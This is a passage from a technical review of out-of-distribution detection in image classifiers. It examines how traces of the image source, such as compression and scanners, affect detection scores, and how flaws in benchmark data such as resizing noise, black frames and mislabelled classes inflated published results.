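The researchers found a V of 0.047 for the standard ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both values are small and partly due to chance. Even if JPEG settings were unrelated to class, this formula would give about 0.03 and 0.04 for datasets of these sizes, because random differences between classes never cancel exactly. After allowing for this, the association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

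Networks trained on ImageNet-21k also encoded more of the traces, and the traces interfered more with their class predictions. This fits the shortcut explanation, but ImageNet-21k also has many more images and finer classes, either of which might make a network more sensitive to fine detail.

Stojnić and colleagues' retraining experiment is much stronger evidence. They defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed the training images, using the class's setting for a chosen percentage and a random setting for the rest. At 0%, the setting is unrelated to the class, while at 100% it narrows 1,000 classes down to about 45. V roughly equals the chosen share. In the cats and dogs example above, if 20% of each class gets that class's own setting and the other 80% is split evenly between the two settings, each class is split 60 to 40 and V is 0.2.

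The researchers trained a new ResNet-50 on each version. At 0% association, a linear classifier identified the JPEG setting from the features only slightly better than chance. As the association grew stronger, its accuracy rose, and so did the interference with class prediction. On ordinary test images, weak associations did no noticeable harm to class accuracy, but strong ones reduced it. When the researchers recompressed the test images with the same class-specific settings, class accuracy increased instead, showing that the networks were using compression to recognise classes.

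All the versions had the same pictures and settings, so the association between class and JPEG setting must have caused the change. The result also held for two other networks of a different design, and when the researchers linked classes to image size instead.

More surprisingly, linking JPEG settings to classes also made networks better at encoding resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to classes. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to use fine pixel detail in general. That seems reasonable, because different processing steps leave similar traces. It also means a shortcut based on one trace could make an OOD score respond to others.

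The experiment is less informative about how much of the sensitivity in ordinary ImageNet networks comes from shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues note that the network trained at 0% encoded less about JPEG than one trained on the original ImageNet, and take this as confirmation that ImageNet's own association matters. But besides removing the association, the 0% version mixed 22 settings within every class, which would teach a network to ignore compression even if the original dataset had no association. The natural V of 0.047 is also well below the levels at which the experiment found its large effects.

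### Camera settings and captions

Stojnić and colleagues looked for similar associations in Re-LAION-2B, a large set of captioned web images. About 40 million of the images still carry a record of the camera settings. The researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found, as expected, that camera settings differed between topics. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land.

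Networks were trained in the way CLIP was, on three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The subsets differed in how strongly topic was associated with camera settings, with a V of 0.166, 0.255 (the natural association) and 0.396. Camera traces interfered most with the networks trained on the 0.396 subset. They tended to interfere least with those trained on the 0.166 subset, which were also the best at recognising classes.

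The researchers also measured how well a linear classifier can identify the traces from the features, but they call this measure "less conclusive" here and consider interference more important. For an OOD score, though, the features matter whether or not they disturb the class prediction, so the unclear result is a real gap.

This experiment is also less controlled than the one with JPEG. The researchers couldn't change the lens used for an existing photograph, so they changed the association by choosing different photographs. The common topics stayed broadly the same across the subsets, but the pictures within them didn't, which could explain some of the difference.

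### Traces that never vary in training

A trace of the source can only serve as a shortcut if it differs between classes. In the tumour experiment, all the training slides came from one scanner, so the scanner's trace couldn't help the network tell one label from another. Shortcut learning therefore can't explain why MDSEns responded so strongly to a new scanner.

A network can be sensitive to something that never varied in training. Suppose its raw output for a class is z = w₁c + w₂t + b, where c measures the content of the image, t measures a trace, and w₁, w₂ and b are numbers set by training. If t is 1 in every training image, only the sum w₂ + b affects the outputs, so a network with w₂ = 0 and b = 5 fits the training data as well as one with w₂ = 5 and b = 0. On an image from a new source, where t is 0, the second network's output drops by 5 and the first's doesn't change. Penalties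 on large weights may shrink w₂ in practice, but they don't generally remove the problem in a deep network.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures of ImageNet's classes generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. A linear classifier could still identify JPEG settings from the network's features 29.9% of the time and amounts of resizing 61.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% and 63.4% for the network trained on real photographs. Varying the JPEG setting at random within every class had nearly made the network ignore it, but keeping it constant did not.

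Stojnić and colleagues suggest another reason: the generator may have learned to imitate the traces in its training photographs, including their links with particular subjects. If so, the artificial pictures contained shortcuts after all. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Recompressing the real ImageNet photographs with one fixed setting, and comparing the result with the 0% version, would have come closer to separating them.

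Experiments with augmentation, the random alteration of training images, offer some further support. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style network with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. The alterations greatly reduced a linear classifier's ability to identify JPEG and other processing settings, but had a smaller and less consistent effect for camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues later found a similar reduction in an ImageNet classifier. We would expect this if networks learn to ignore a property by seeing it vary. But the same alterations would also weaken a shortcut by making the trace less reliable, so these results don't show which explanation is right. Ramos and colleagues also mention an exception, the SigLIP family of caption-trained models, which encodes relatively little about JPEG despite being trained without heavy augmentation.

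### Filters that respond to any change

An image network may also keep traces of the source without learning to. Its early layers apply small filters, many of which measure differences between nearby pixels. In the sharpening example, the values at the edge go from 40 to 100, so a filter that subtracts each pixel from the next would give 60. After sharpening, the values go from 20 to 120, and the same filter gives 100. This would happen even if the network had never been trained on a sharpened image, and later layers could pass the change on.

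Stojnić and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they tested how well a linear classifier could identify the traces from each of ResNet-50's five successive blocks of layers. They compared a network trained on the original ImageNet with one trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and classes. In both networks, accuracy was already high after the second block and rose further after the third. In the later blocks, it began to fall in the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept rising in the one trained with the link.

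Early layers thus respond to traces whether or not the traces are especially useful for naming classes. But both networks were trained, and even the original ImageNet contains a weak association between traces and classes, so the result doesn't show that untrained filters would respond to traces too. Testing that requires a network with random weights, which the comparison didn't include.

The fall in the later blocks suggests that ordinary class training removes some of the source's trace before the last layer, where most OOD scores get their features. A score that also uses earlier layers, such as MDSEns, may pick up more of that trace.

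## How does a change of source move an OOD score?

A new scanner or camera can change an image's features even when the image shows a familiar class. Suppose a network maps an image to the feature vector h, and maps an image of the same scene from a new source to h + δ. The effect on an OOD score depends on the direction of δ and on the score's formula. Maximum softmax probability, entropy and energy depend only on the class outputs, so δ affects them only if it changes those outputs. Distance scores use the features directly, including parts that don't affect the class outputs.

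### Softmax probability and entropy

The raw output for class c is

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The vector w_c holds the weights for that class, and b_c is a constant. When the features change by δ, the output changes by w_c · δ. Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so a trace changes MSP only if it shifts some classes' outputs more than others.

The earlier example had raw outputs of 3, 1 and 0 and an MSP of 0.84. If a trace lowers the first output by 1, the MSP drops to 0.67 and the image looks less familiar. If the trace instead raises that output by 1, the MSP increases to 0.94 and the image looks more familiar.

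Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. With natural logarithms, the outputs above have an entropy of 0.52, while outputs of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 have an entropy of 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. As with MSP, a trace can change entropy only by changing the differences between outputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a score equivalent to entropy and found that its AUROCs closely tracked those of MSP.

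### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards:

E = −log Σ exp(z_i)

A higher energy means a less familiar input. Outputs of 3, 1 and 0 have an MSP of 0.84 and an energy of −3.17. If a trace lowers all three outputs by 2, MSP stays the same but energy rises to −1.17.

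The overall level of the logits can be informative. Liu and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number that had nearly equal MSPs (1.0 and 0.99) but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. But these datasets differ from CIFAR-10 in both class and source, so the improvement could come from greater sensitivity to either.

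Energy is less closely tied to the probability density of the inputs than Liu and colleagues' argument suggests. They reason that energy follows this density because training lowers the energy of the training data. But the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, doesn't change if every output rises by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the overall level of the outputs, which is the information that energy adds to MSP. A network could let a trace that never varied in training contribute equally to every output. A new source would then change the energy without affecting the class probabilities.

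Energy also depends on the length of the feature vector. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, observe that ID features tend to lie farther from the origin than OOD features. If the constants b_c are zero, halving the features halves the outputs, so 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. MSP falls to 0.63 and energy rises to −1.96. A source that softens edges might shorten the feature vector, because filters that measure differences between pixels respond less to soft edges, though later layers could compensate.

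### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class, relative to how much the training features vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The squared distance is

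M = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A larger distance means a less familiar input. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent form that shows more clearly how a trace enters. For a single class, one can choose directions in feature space along which the training features are uncorrelated, and the squared distance becomes

M = Σ y_i² / λ_i

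Here y_i is the image's deviation from the mean in direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the training features in that direction. A deviation counts for more when the training features varied little in that direction.

Suppose there is one class and two directions, content and the trace. In the training data, their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so their variances are 1 and 0.01. A new source shifts the known class by 0.5 along the trace. A new class from the training source is shifted by 3 along content. Both have the same spread as the training data.

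- For ID data, the expected squared distance is 1/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 2.
- For the known class from the new source, the expected squared deviation along the trace is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26. The expected squared distance is 1/1 + 0.26/0.01 = 27.
- For the new class from the training source, the expected squared deviation along content is 1 + 3² = 10. The expected squared distance is 10/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 11.

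The known class from the new source therefore looks much further out of distribution than the new class. If both directions follow normal distributions, its AUROC against ID data is 99.9%, compared with 94.7% for the new class.

The ranking comes from the division by variance. Without it, the expected squared distances would be 1.01 for ID data, 1.26 for the known class and 10.01 for the new class. Lee and Kang describe the division as whitening, a rescaling of the features after which the Mahalanobis distance is an ordinary distance. In the example, whitening stretches the trace direction tenfold, so the shift of 0.5 in that direction becomes 5, while the content shift remains 3.

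A shift of five standard deviations is much rarer in the training data than a shift of three, so the image from the new source is more unusual and the formula correctly gives it a larger distance. But that distance isn't evidence of a new class.

A new class from a new source would have an expected squared distance of 10/1 + 0.26/0.01 = 36. This is 34 more than for ID data, and 25 of that 34 comes from the trace. A benchmark that changes both class and source could therefore give a high AUROC mainly because of the trace.

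### Do real networks have directions like these?

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that low-variance directions matter a great deal for OOD detection in practice, though they contribute little to classification. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they ordered the 512 feature directions from highest to lowest variance. A linear classifier using only the first nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

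They then measured how well a Mahalanobis distance could separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Using one overall mean instead of class means, they got an AUROC of 93.9% with all 512 directions. They got the same AUROC with only the 503 low-variance directions, which were almost useless for predicting the class.

We would expect this if source traces were responsible, but it doesn't show that they were. House numbers could also differ from animals and vehicles in directions the classifier had no reason to use. A same-class control on the same directions would help settle this.

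Training can also make some variances very small. Liu and Qin describe neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of each class towards a single point, though ordinary networks may show this only in part. A score that divides by these shrinking variances magnifies any deviation that doesn't shrink too. But the variance of content shrinks as well, so collapse alone doesn't determine whether new sources or new classes get the higher score.

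The choice of layer matters too. Lee and colleagues also compute the distance at several layers and take a weighted sum, as does MDSEns, the score in the tumour experiment. Combining layers raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 93.9% to 98.4%. Part of the gain may come from stronger source traces in the earlier layers, but it may also come from other information in those layers or from fitting the weights on OOD examples.

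### Training on several sources

The ranking in the example can change if the training data come from several sources. Suppose the average trace varies between sources with a standard deviation of 0.5, while each source still has a standard deviation of 0.1 around its own average. The total variance along the trace is now 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. A known class from a new source, shifted by 0.5 from the overall average, has an expected squared distance of 1/1 + 0.26/0.26 = 2, the same as ID data. A new class from the training sources still has an expected squared distance of 11.

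A smaller difference between the sources is enough for the new class to rank higher. The two expected distances are equal when the total standard deviation along the trace is about 0.16, and above that the new class's distance is larger.

But each class has to include several sources. Suppose every scan of one disease comes from one hospital, and every scan of another disease from a second hospital. The covariance matrix measures variation around each class's own mean, so the difference between hospitals becomes part of the class means. Within each class, the trace still has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A scan of the first disease from the second hospital could then get a very high score, even though the training data included both the disease and the hospital.

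The benefit also covers only the traces that vary in the training data. A collection from ten scanners may vary widely in brightness but have only one compression setting, so a new setting could still produce a large distance. Training on several sources would probably also change the network's features, which the example holds fixed.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, don't model the features with means and variances. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the test image to its k-th nearest training image:

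r_k = ‖ h/‖h‖ − h_(k)/‖h_(k)‖ ‖

Here h_(k) is the feature vector of the k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The scaling removes any trace that only changes the features' length.

Other traces still affect the distance, but dividing by a small variance doesn't magnify them. Their effect depends on how tightly the training images are packed. Suppose a trace moves an image by 0.5, at right angles to the line between it and its fiftieth-nearest neighbour. A starting distance of 0.1 to that neighbour would grow to 0.51, but a starting distance of 1 would grow only to 1.12. These figures are rough because other training images may be closer after the move.

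Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Across five OOD datasets, the AUROC ranged from 69.6% to 98.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 89.9% to 96.8% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC may vary more because the distance depends heavily on whether a dataset differs in a low-variance direction, which could reflect either class or source.

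For a nearest-neighbour score, the number of training examples from each source matters more than the overall variance. With k = 50, twenty similar training images from a new scanner are too few to include the fiftieth neighbour, but a hundred might be enough.

### Residual scores

Residual scores measure the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first find the D directions that account for most of the training features' size. These directions form what they call the principal space. They remove the part of h that lies in it and call the length of the remainder the residual, R. The ViM score is equivalent to

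αR − log Σ exp(z_i)

The second term is the energy. A high score means the input is unfamiliar. The constant α is the average largest output divided by the average residual, both taken over the training data.

If the principal space in the worked example contains only the content direction, the residual is the size of the deviation along the trace. It averages 0.50 for the known class from the new source, but 0.08 for both ID data and the new class from the training source, so it does not separate the new class from ID data at all.

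The constant α magnifies this difference. If the largest output averages 10 in training, α is about 125. The first term of ViM then averages 10 for ID data and for the new class, but about 63 for the known class from the new source. Only the energy term could detect the new class. In a real network, new classes may also have unusual residuals, so the first term rarely separates a new source from a new class this clearly.

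The ViM paper presents using such information as an advantage, because the class outputs leave it out. One part of the features can change without affecting any output, and a simple score based on the size of that part separated ImageNet from a set of texture photographs with an AUROC of 95.5%. This also means that a score can change when the prediction doesn't, as ViM's did when Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich.

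Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, replace the principal space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the features and rebuilds them. The residual is the vector r = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the rebuilt version. They then score it with a Mahalanobis distance:

S = rᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ r

Here Σ_r is the covariance of the residuals on ID data. Compared with the plain length of an autoencoder's residual, this score raised the AUROC from 86.5% to 93.4% for a scanner change in the tumour data, and from 77.8% to 83.4% for the new-tumour domains. Dividing by variance seems to have helped with both, but the second gain may partly reflect the change of source, since most of those domains also change the scanner or staining.

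### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks from different random starting weights and average their class probabilities:

p_E = (1/M) Σ_m p_m

They measure disagreement by adding up how far each network's probabilities are from the average:

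Disagreement = Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p_E), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.74. If both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but the disagreement is zero.

Networks can disagree when a trace that never varied in training changes, because each may respond to the change differently. Suppose two networks both favour the correct class by 3 units of raw output, which gives it a probability of 0.95. A new source leaves the first network's outputs unchanged but lowers the second one's output for that class by 5. The second network then gives the class a probability of 0.12, so the two disagree about a familiar object.

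Random starting weights don't guarantee such differences, though. Networks with the same design and training data may learn the same shortcut, or their early filters may respond to a trace in the same way. Their outputs would then change together, and their disagreement could stay low even if all the predictions were wrong.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a similar limitation with new classes. They trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. A trace could produce similar agreement if it made an unfamiliar image look more like a known class to every network.

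### When a new source looks more familiar

A change of source can make an image look less familiar, as it must in the worked example, where the new source adds a shift and changes nothing else. But a new source can also remove variation, which can make an image look more familiar.

Suppose a new source has low contrast, which halves each image's deviation from the class mean along content and leaves the trace unchanged. For a known class, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.25/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.25, compared with 2 for ID data. On average, images of the known class therefore score as more familiar when they come from the new source than when they come from the training source.

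The same source can also make a new class harder to detect. The content shift falls from 3 to 1.5, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5. The expected squared deviation along content is then 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and the expected squared distance is 3.5 instead of 11. A detector that would have caught the new class in images from the training source could accept most images of that class from this source.

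Scores based on the class outputs can reverse for another reason. If the network learned a trace as a shortcut to one class, an unfamiliar object with the same trace could have a high MSP and a low energy. On the scanner change in MaRS, Di Salvo and colleagues got 46.7% with MSP, slightly below chance, but 92.6% with a version of the Mahalanobis distance.

High confidence on an unfamiliar input isn't enough to show a reversal. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its MSP on the noise averaged 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits.

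### Likelihoods from generative models

Researchers found a similar problem with generative models that assign a probability density p(x), called the likelihood, to a whole image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 that gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures. An OOD score that flags images with low likelihoods would therefore tend to flag CIFAR-10's pictures before SVHN's.

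A model can assign a higher likelihood to an unfamiliar dataset than to its training data when the unfamiliar images have less contrast. Suppose each pixel value in the training data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Another dataset has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The average log-likelihood per value is −1.42 on the training distribution and −1.04 on the other dataset. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so images from the unfamiliar dataset score about 1,150 higher on average. Their pixel values stay closer to the mean, where the density is highest.

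The 2018 paper also analyses a version of Glow, a model that converts images into simple random variables through reversible steps. For this version, the result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN would hold whatever parameter values training produced, so more training wouldn't fix it. The paper concludes more cautiously that the models it tested seem to capture low-level statistics more than high-level content.

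Backgrounds can have a large influence on an image's log-likelihood, which is a sum over all its pixels, because the background often covers more of the image than the object does. The pixels of a plain background are easy to predict from their neighbours, so they can give an image a high likelihood whatever object is in front of them. Product photographs on white backgrounds might therefore be scored as in-distribution by a model that was never trained on images of those products.

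One possible correction is to train a second model on background statistics alone and subtract its log-likelihood from the first model's. Another is to adjust the score for the image's simplicity, measured, for example, by how small a file it compresses to. Either could reduce the influence of only the low-level statistics it measures.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* notes that generative models can detect OOD inputs with other measures or modified training. Liu and colleagues instead computed energy from a classifier, which doesn't have to predict every pixel, citing the unreliability of generative models' likelihoods. Energy can also change with the source, though, since the classifier's outputs may depend on traces the source leaves in the image.

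## Which benchmark results came from flaws in the test data?

Some of the highest scores on early OOD benchmarks came partly from mistakes in preparing or labelling the test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, contain photographs of only 32 × 32 pixels. Researchers who trained on them needed other small images as OOD data, so they shrank or cropped larger ones from other datasets. Common choices were LSUN, which contains scenes such as classrooms and bridges, and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

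Many papers used the same ready-made copies, released online with a score called ODIN. ODIN is a variant of MSP that slightly alters each image to raise its top softmax probability, then uses the raised probability as the score. The alteration tends to raise the probability more for ID images. Three of the six datasets in the comparison of energy with MSP described earlier were resized LSUN, cropped LSUN and iSUN (another resized set of scenes).

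### Noise from resizing

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that the resized LSUN and ImageNet pictures contained artificial noise, which they blamed on broken image operations. To find out whether the noise alone gave the pictures away, they designed a score that needs no neural network. It starts from an image's total variation, summed over all pairs of neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)²

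A row of pixels with values 50, 52, 54 and 56 has a total variation of 12. Noise that alternately adds and subtracts 5 turns the row into 55, 47, 59 and 51, with a total variation of 272. The smoothness score is the distance from the training average:

s(x) = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |

An image can therefore score as OOD because it is unusually noisy or smooth. Tack and colleagues also made new versions of both datasets with a standard resizing function and measured how well the smoothness score separated each test set from CIFAR-10.

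| Test set | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, old resized copy | 95.7% |
| LSUN, new version | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, old resized copy | 90.5% |
| ImageNet, new version | 52.8% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

On the old LSUN copy, the smoothness score did slightly better than some scores that use a trained network, even though it uses no information about what the pictures show. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) reports 91.4% for MSP, 94.2% for energy and 94.6% for ODIN on resized LSUN.

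The new versions differ from the old ones in content as well as resizing, because Tack and colleagues drew the new LSUN pictures from LSUN's training set and the new ImageNet pictures from 26 selected classes. The change in content probably matters little for LSUN, where both versions show the same kinds of scene. SVHN's 85.9% shows that a simple statistic can separate two datasets even when the files are undamaged.

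Anirudh and Thiagarajan ran a better-controlled test. They shrank the same 10,000 LSUN pictures in four ways and scored all four versions with the same networks. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new pixel and discards the rest, which turns fine patterns into jagged noise. The other three methods average over surrounding pixels. The table gives the FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

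| Score | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The Gram-matrix score measures whether pairs of units in the network respond together more or less strongly than they did in training. It looked almost perfect on the nearest-neighbour version, the one most like the old benchmark. On the other versions it missed nearly half the OOD pictures, and with two of the three averaging methods it did worse than plain MSP. Only the resizing differed between versions, so it must have caused the change.

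AMP, Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method, was much steadier on CIFAR-10, although its FPR95 also roughly doubled. On CIFAR-100, every score got worse without the jagged noise. Energy's FPR95 rose from 52.4% with nearest-neighbour resizing to 84.9% with bilinear, which moved it from well ahead of MSP to slightly behind it.

### Black frames around cropped images

The cropped copies had a different fault. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) found that every cropped Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN image in the ODIN collection had a black frame two pixels wide. The files measured 36 × 36 pixels, the size of a 32 × 32 crop with two pixels added on each side, and the researchers suspected that the frame was a mistake.

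They tested the pictures with and without the frame, using two network designs and both CIFAR datasets. These are the AUROCs for one design, a Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Tiny-ImageNet, framed | Tiny-ImageNet, no frame | LSUN, framed | LSUN, no frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.9% | 91.8% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| ODIN | 95.9% | 92.2% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.0% | 98.5% | 92.7% | 96.9% |

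Techapanurak and colleagues expected the frame to make detection easier, and for MSP and ODIN it did. In all eight combinations of network, training set and test set, removing the frame lowered MSP's results by 1.6 to 4.5 points and ODIN's by 2.1 to 6.8. But Mahalanobis did better without the frame in seven of the eight. As a result, ODIN beats Mahalanobis on framed LSUN pictures but does worse than it on the same pictures without frames.

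Techapanurak and colleagues don't explain why a black border would make a picture look more familiar. It may be because networks for CIFAR usually train on randomly shifted pictures, with black filling the gap at the edge, so they have seen dark borders before. For Mahalanobis and ODIN, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the border's effect, because the researchers tuned both scores separately on examples of each version. MSP has nothing to tune, so its drop comes from the border.

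### Known classes counted as OOD

Test pictures can be wrongly labelled OOD even when they are perfectly prepared. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated that about 15% of Tiny-ImageNet's test pictures show classes that are also in CIFAR-10, including six breeds of dog and three kinds of cat. The usual benchmark counted them all as OOD because they came from another dataset, so it penalized detectors for correctly accepting a Chihuahua as a dog.

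Some arithmetic shows how strongly this favours a detector that responds to the source dataset. Suppose there are 10,000 test pictures from each dataset, and 15% of the Tiny-ImageNet pictures show known classes. One hypothetical score perfectly separates known from unknown classes, and another perfectly separates the two datasets. Both rank pictures within each group at random.

| | OOD means "from Tiny-ImageNet" | OOD means "new class" |
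|---|---|---|
| Score that depends only on class | AUROC 92.5%, FPR95 14% | AUROC 100%, FPR95 0% |
| Score that depends only on source | AUROC 100%, FPR95 0% | AUROC 93.5%, FPR95 62% |

Under the old labels, the score that recognises classes perfectly gets a mediocre result, while the score that ignores class gets a perfect one. Yang, Wang and colleagues built their SC-OOD benchmarks with the labels in the right-hand column. They relabelled whole classes, such as Chihuahua, as in-distribution, then searched the remaining pictures by hand for known objects. They tested three existing detectors under both sets of labels, with CIFAR-10 as the training set and Tiny-ImageNet as the other dataset.

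| Detector | FPR95, old labels | FPR95, SC-OOD | AUROC, old labels | AUROC, SC-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |

By FPR95, the ranking reversed completely. MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree on a supply of OOD examples, went from first to last.

Yang, Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the detectors were overfitting to low-level differences between the datasets. The FPR95 values do resemble the 62% of the score that depends only on source, but the AUROCs are lower than relabelling alone would predict. To end up with an AUROC near 90%, a detector that still separated the two datasets almost perfectly would have to rate Tiny-ImageNet's dogs and cats as more OOD than its other pictures at least about 70% of the time, which seems unlikely. Anirudh and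 Thiagarajan describe SC-OOD as correcting labels and also removing resizing artefacts, which would account for the rest of the drop. The table therefore probably reflects both flaws.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also call the difference between CIFAR's dogs and ImageNet's dogs negligible. It may be negligible to a person, but it was large enough for the detectors to separate the two datasets almost without error.

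The full benchmarks apply the same sorting to more datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists Textures, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet, LSUN, Places365 and whichever CIFAR dataset the network didn't train on. But correct labels don't remove the difference in source. In the example, the hypothetical score that ignores class still gets an AUROC of 93.5%, because all the OOD pictures but few of the ID ones come from the other dataset.

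### ImageNet objects in ImageNet's OOD sets

The same labelling problem is worse for networks trained on ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover a lot of what people photograph. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random pictures from each of several popular out-of-distribution datasets. They counted a picture as contaminated if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background.

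| OOD dataset | Pictures with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (living things) | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole OOD category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as hayfields in Places do with hay in ImageNet. In other cases an OOD picture happens to contain an ImageNet object, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped". Choosing OOD pictures from ImageNet-21k keeps the source similar but makes overlap hard to avoid. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked five datasets drawn from ImageNet-21k and found contamination of between 20% and 53% in each.

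Contamination can penalise a better network. One picture shows a flying fox, a large bat, in front of some oranges. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as a failure to reject an OOD picture. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejected the picture, which counts as a success. It is debatable whether "orange" is a good answer, since someone sorting animals would want the picture rejected, but leaving such pictures out of the test data avoids the question.

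When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from Species, the vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points respectively, so the contaminated test sets had understated the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP.

These drops also give a rough comparison of known and new classes within one dataset. Dividing each drop by the share of contaminated pictures gives the difference between the detector's acceptance rates for contaminated and clean pictures. For Species, the difference is about 58 percentage points with Mahalanobis and 45 with MSP. If a score depended only on the source, the detector would accept both kinds equally often, and removing the contaminated pictures wouldn't change its FPR95. The Mahalanobis distance may still respond to source traces in this network, but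 here it clearly responds to content too.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, to replace the contaminated sets. They inspected every picture themselves and dropped any that might contain an ImageNet object. Most of the classes come from the Species dataset, so NINCO corrects the labels but does not match ImageNet's image source. ImageNet-OOD came out later the same year and was designed to limit both problems.

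They also tried artificial images that any detector ought to reject, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, both the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted all the rectangles, while MSP rejected them all. So a score that detects unfamiliar photographs well can still miss a blank image from a broken camera.

### What a 2026 paper still uses

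Some of the old test sets remain in use. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare a new method, DART, with 19 others. When they train on CIFAR-100, their OOD data include LSUN and iSUN images resized to 32 × 32 pixels. They don't specify in their dataset descriptions which copies they used or how the images were resized, so the images may contain the old noise.

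Their ImageNet tests have a clearer problem. They mention NINCO as a way to reduce contamination, but they test on ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist and two scene collections, Places and SUN. The Places pictures come from the same 50-category selection that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, and they found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the pictures they checked.

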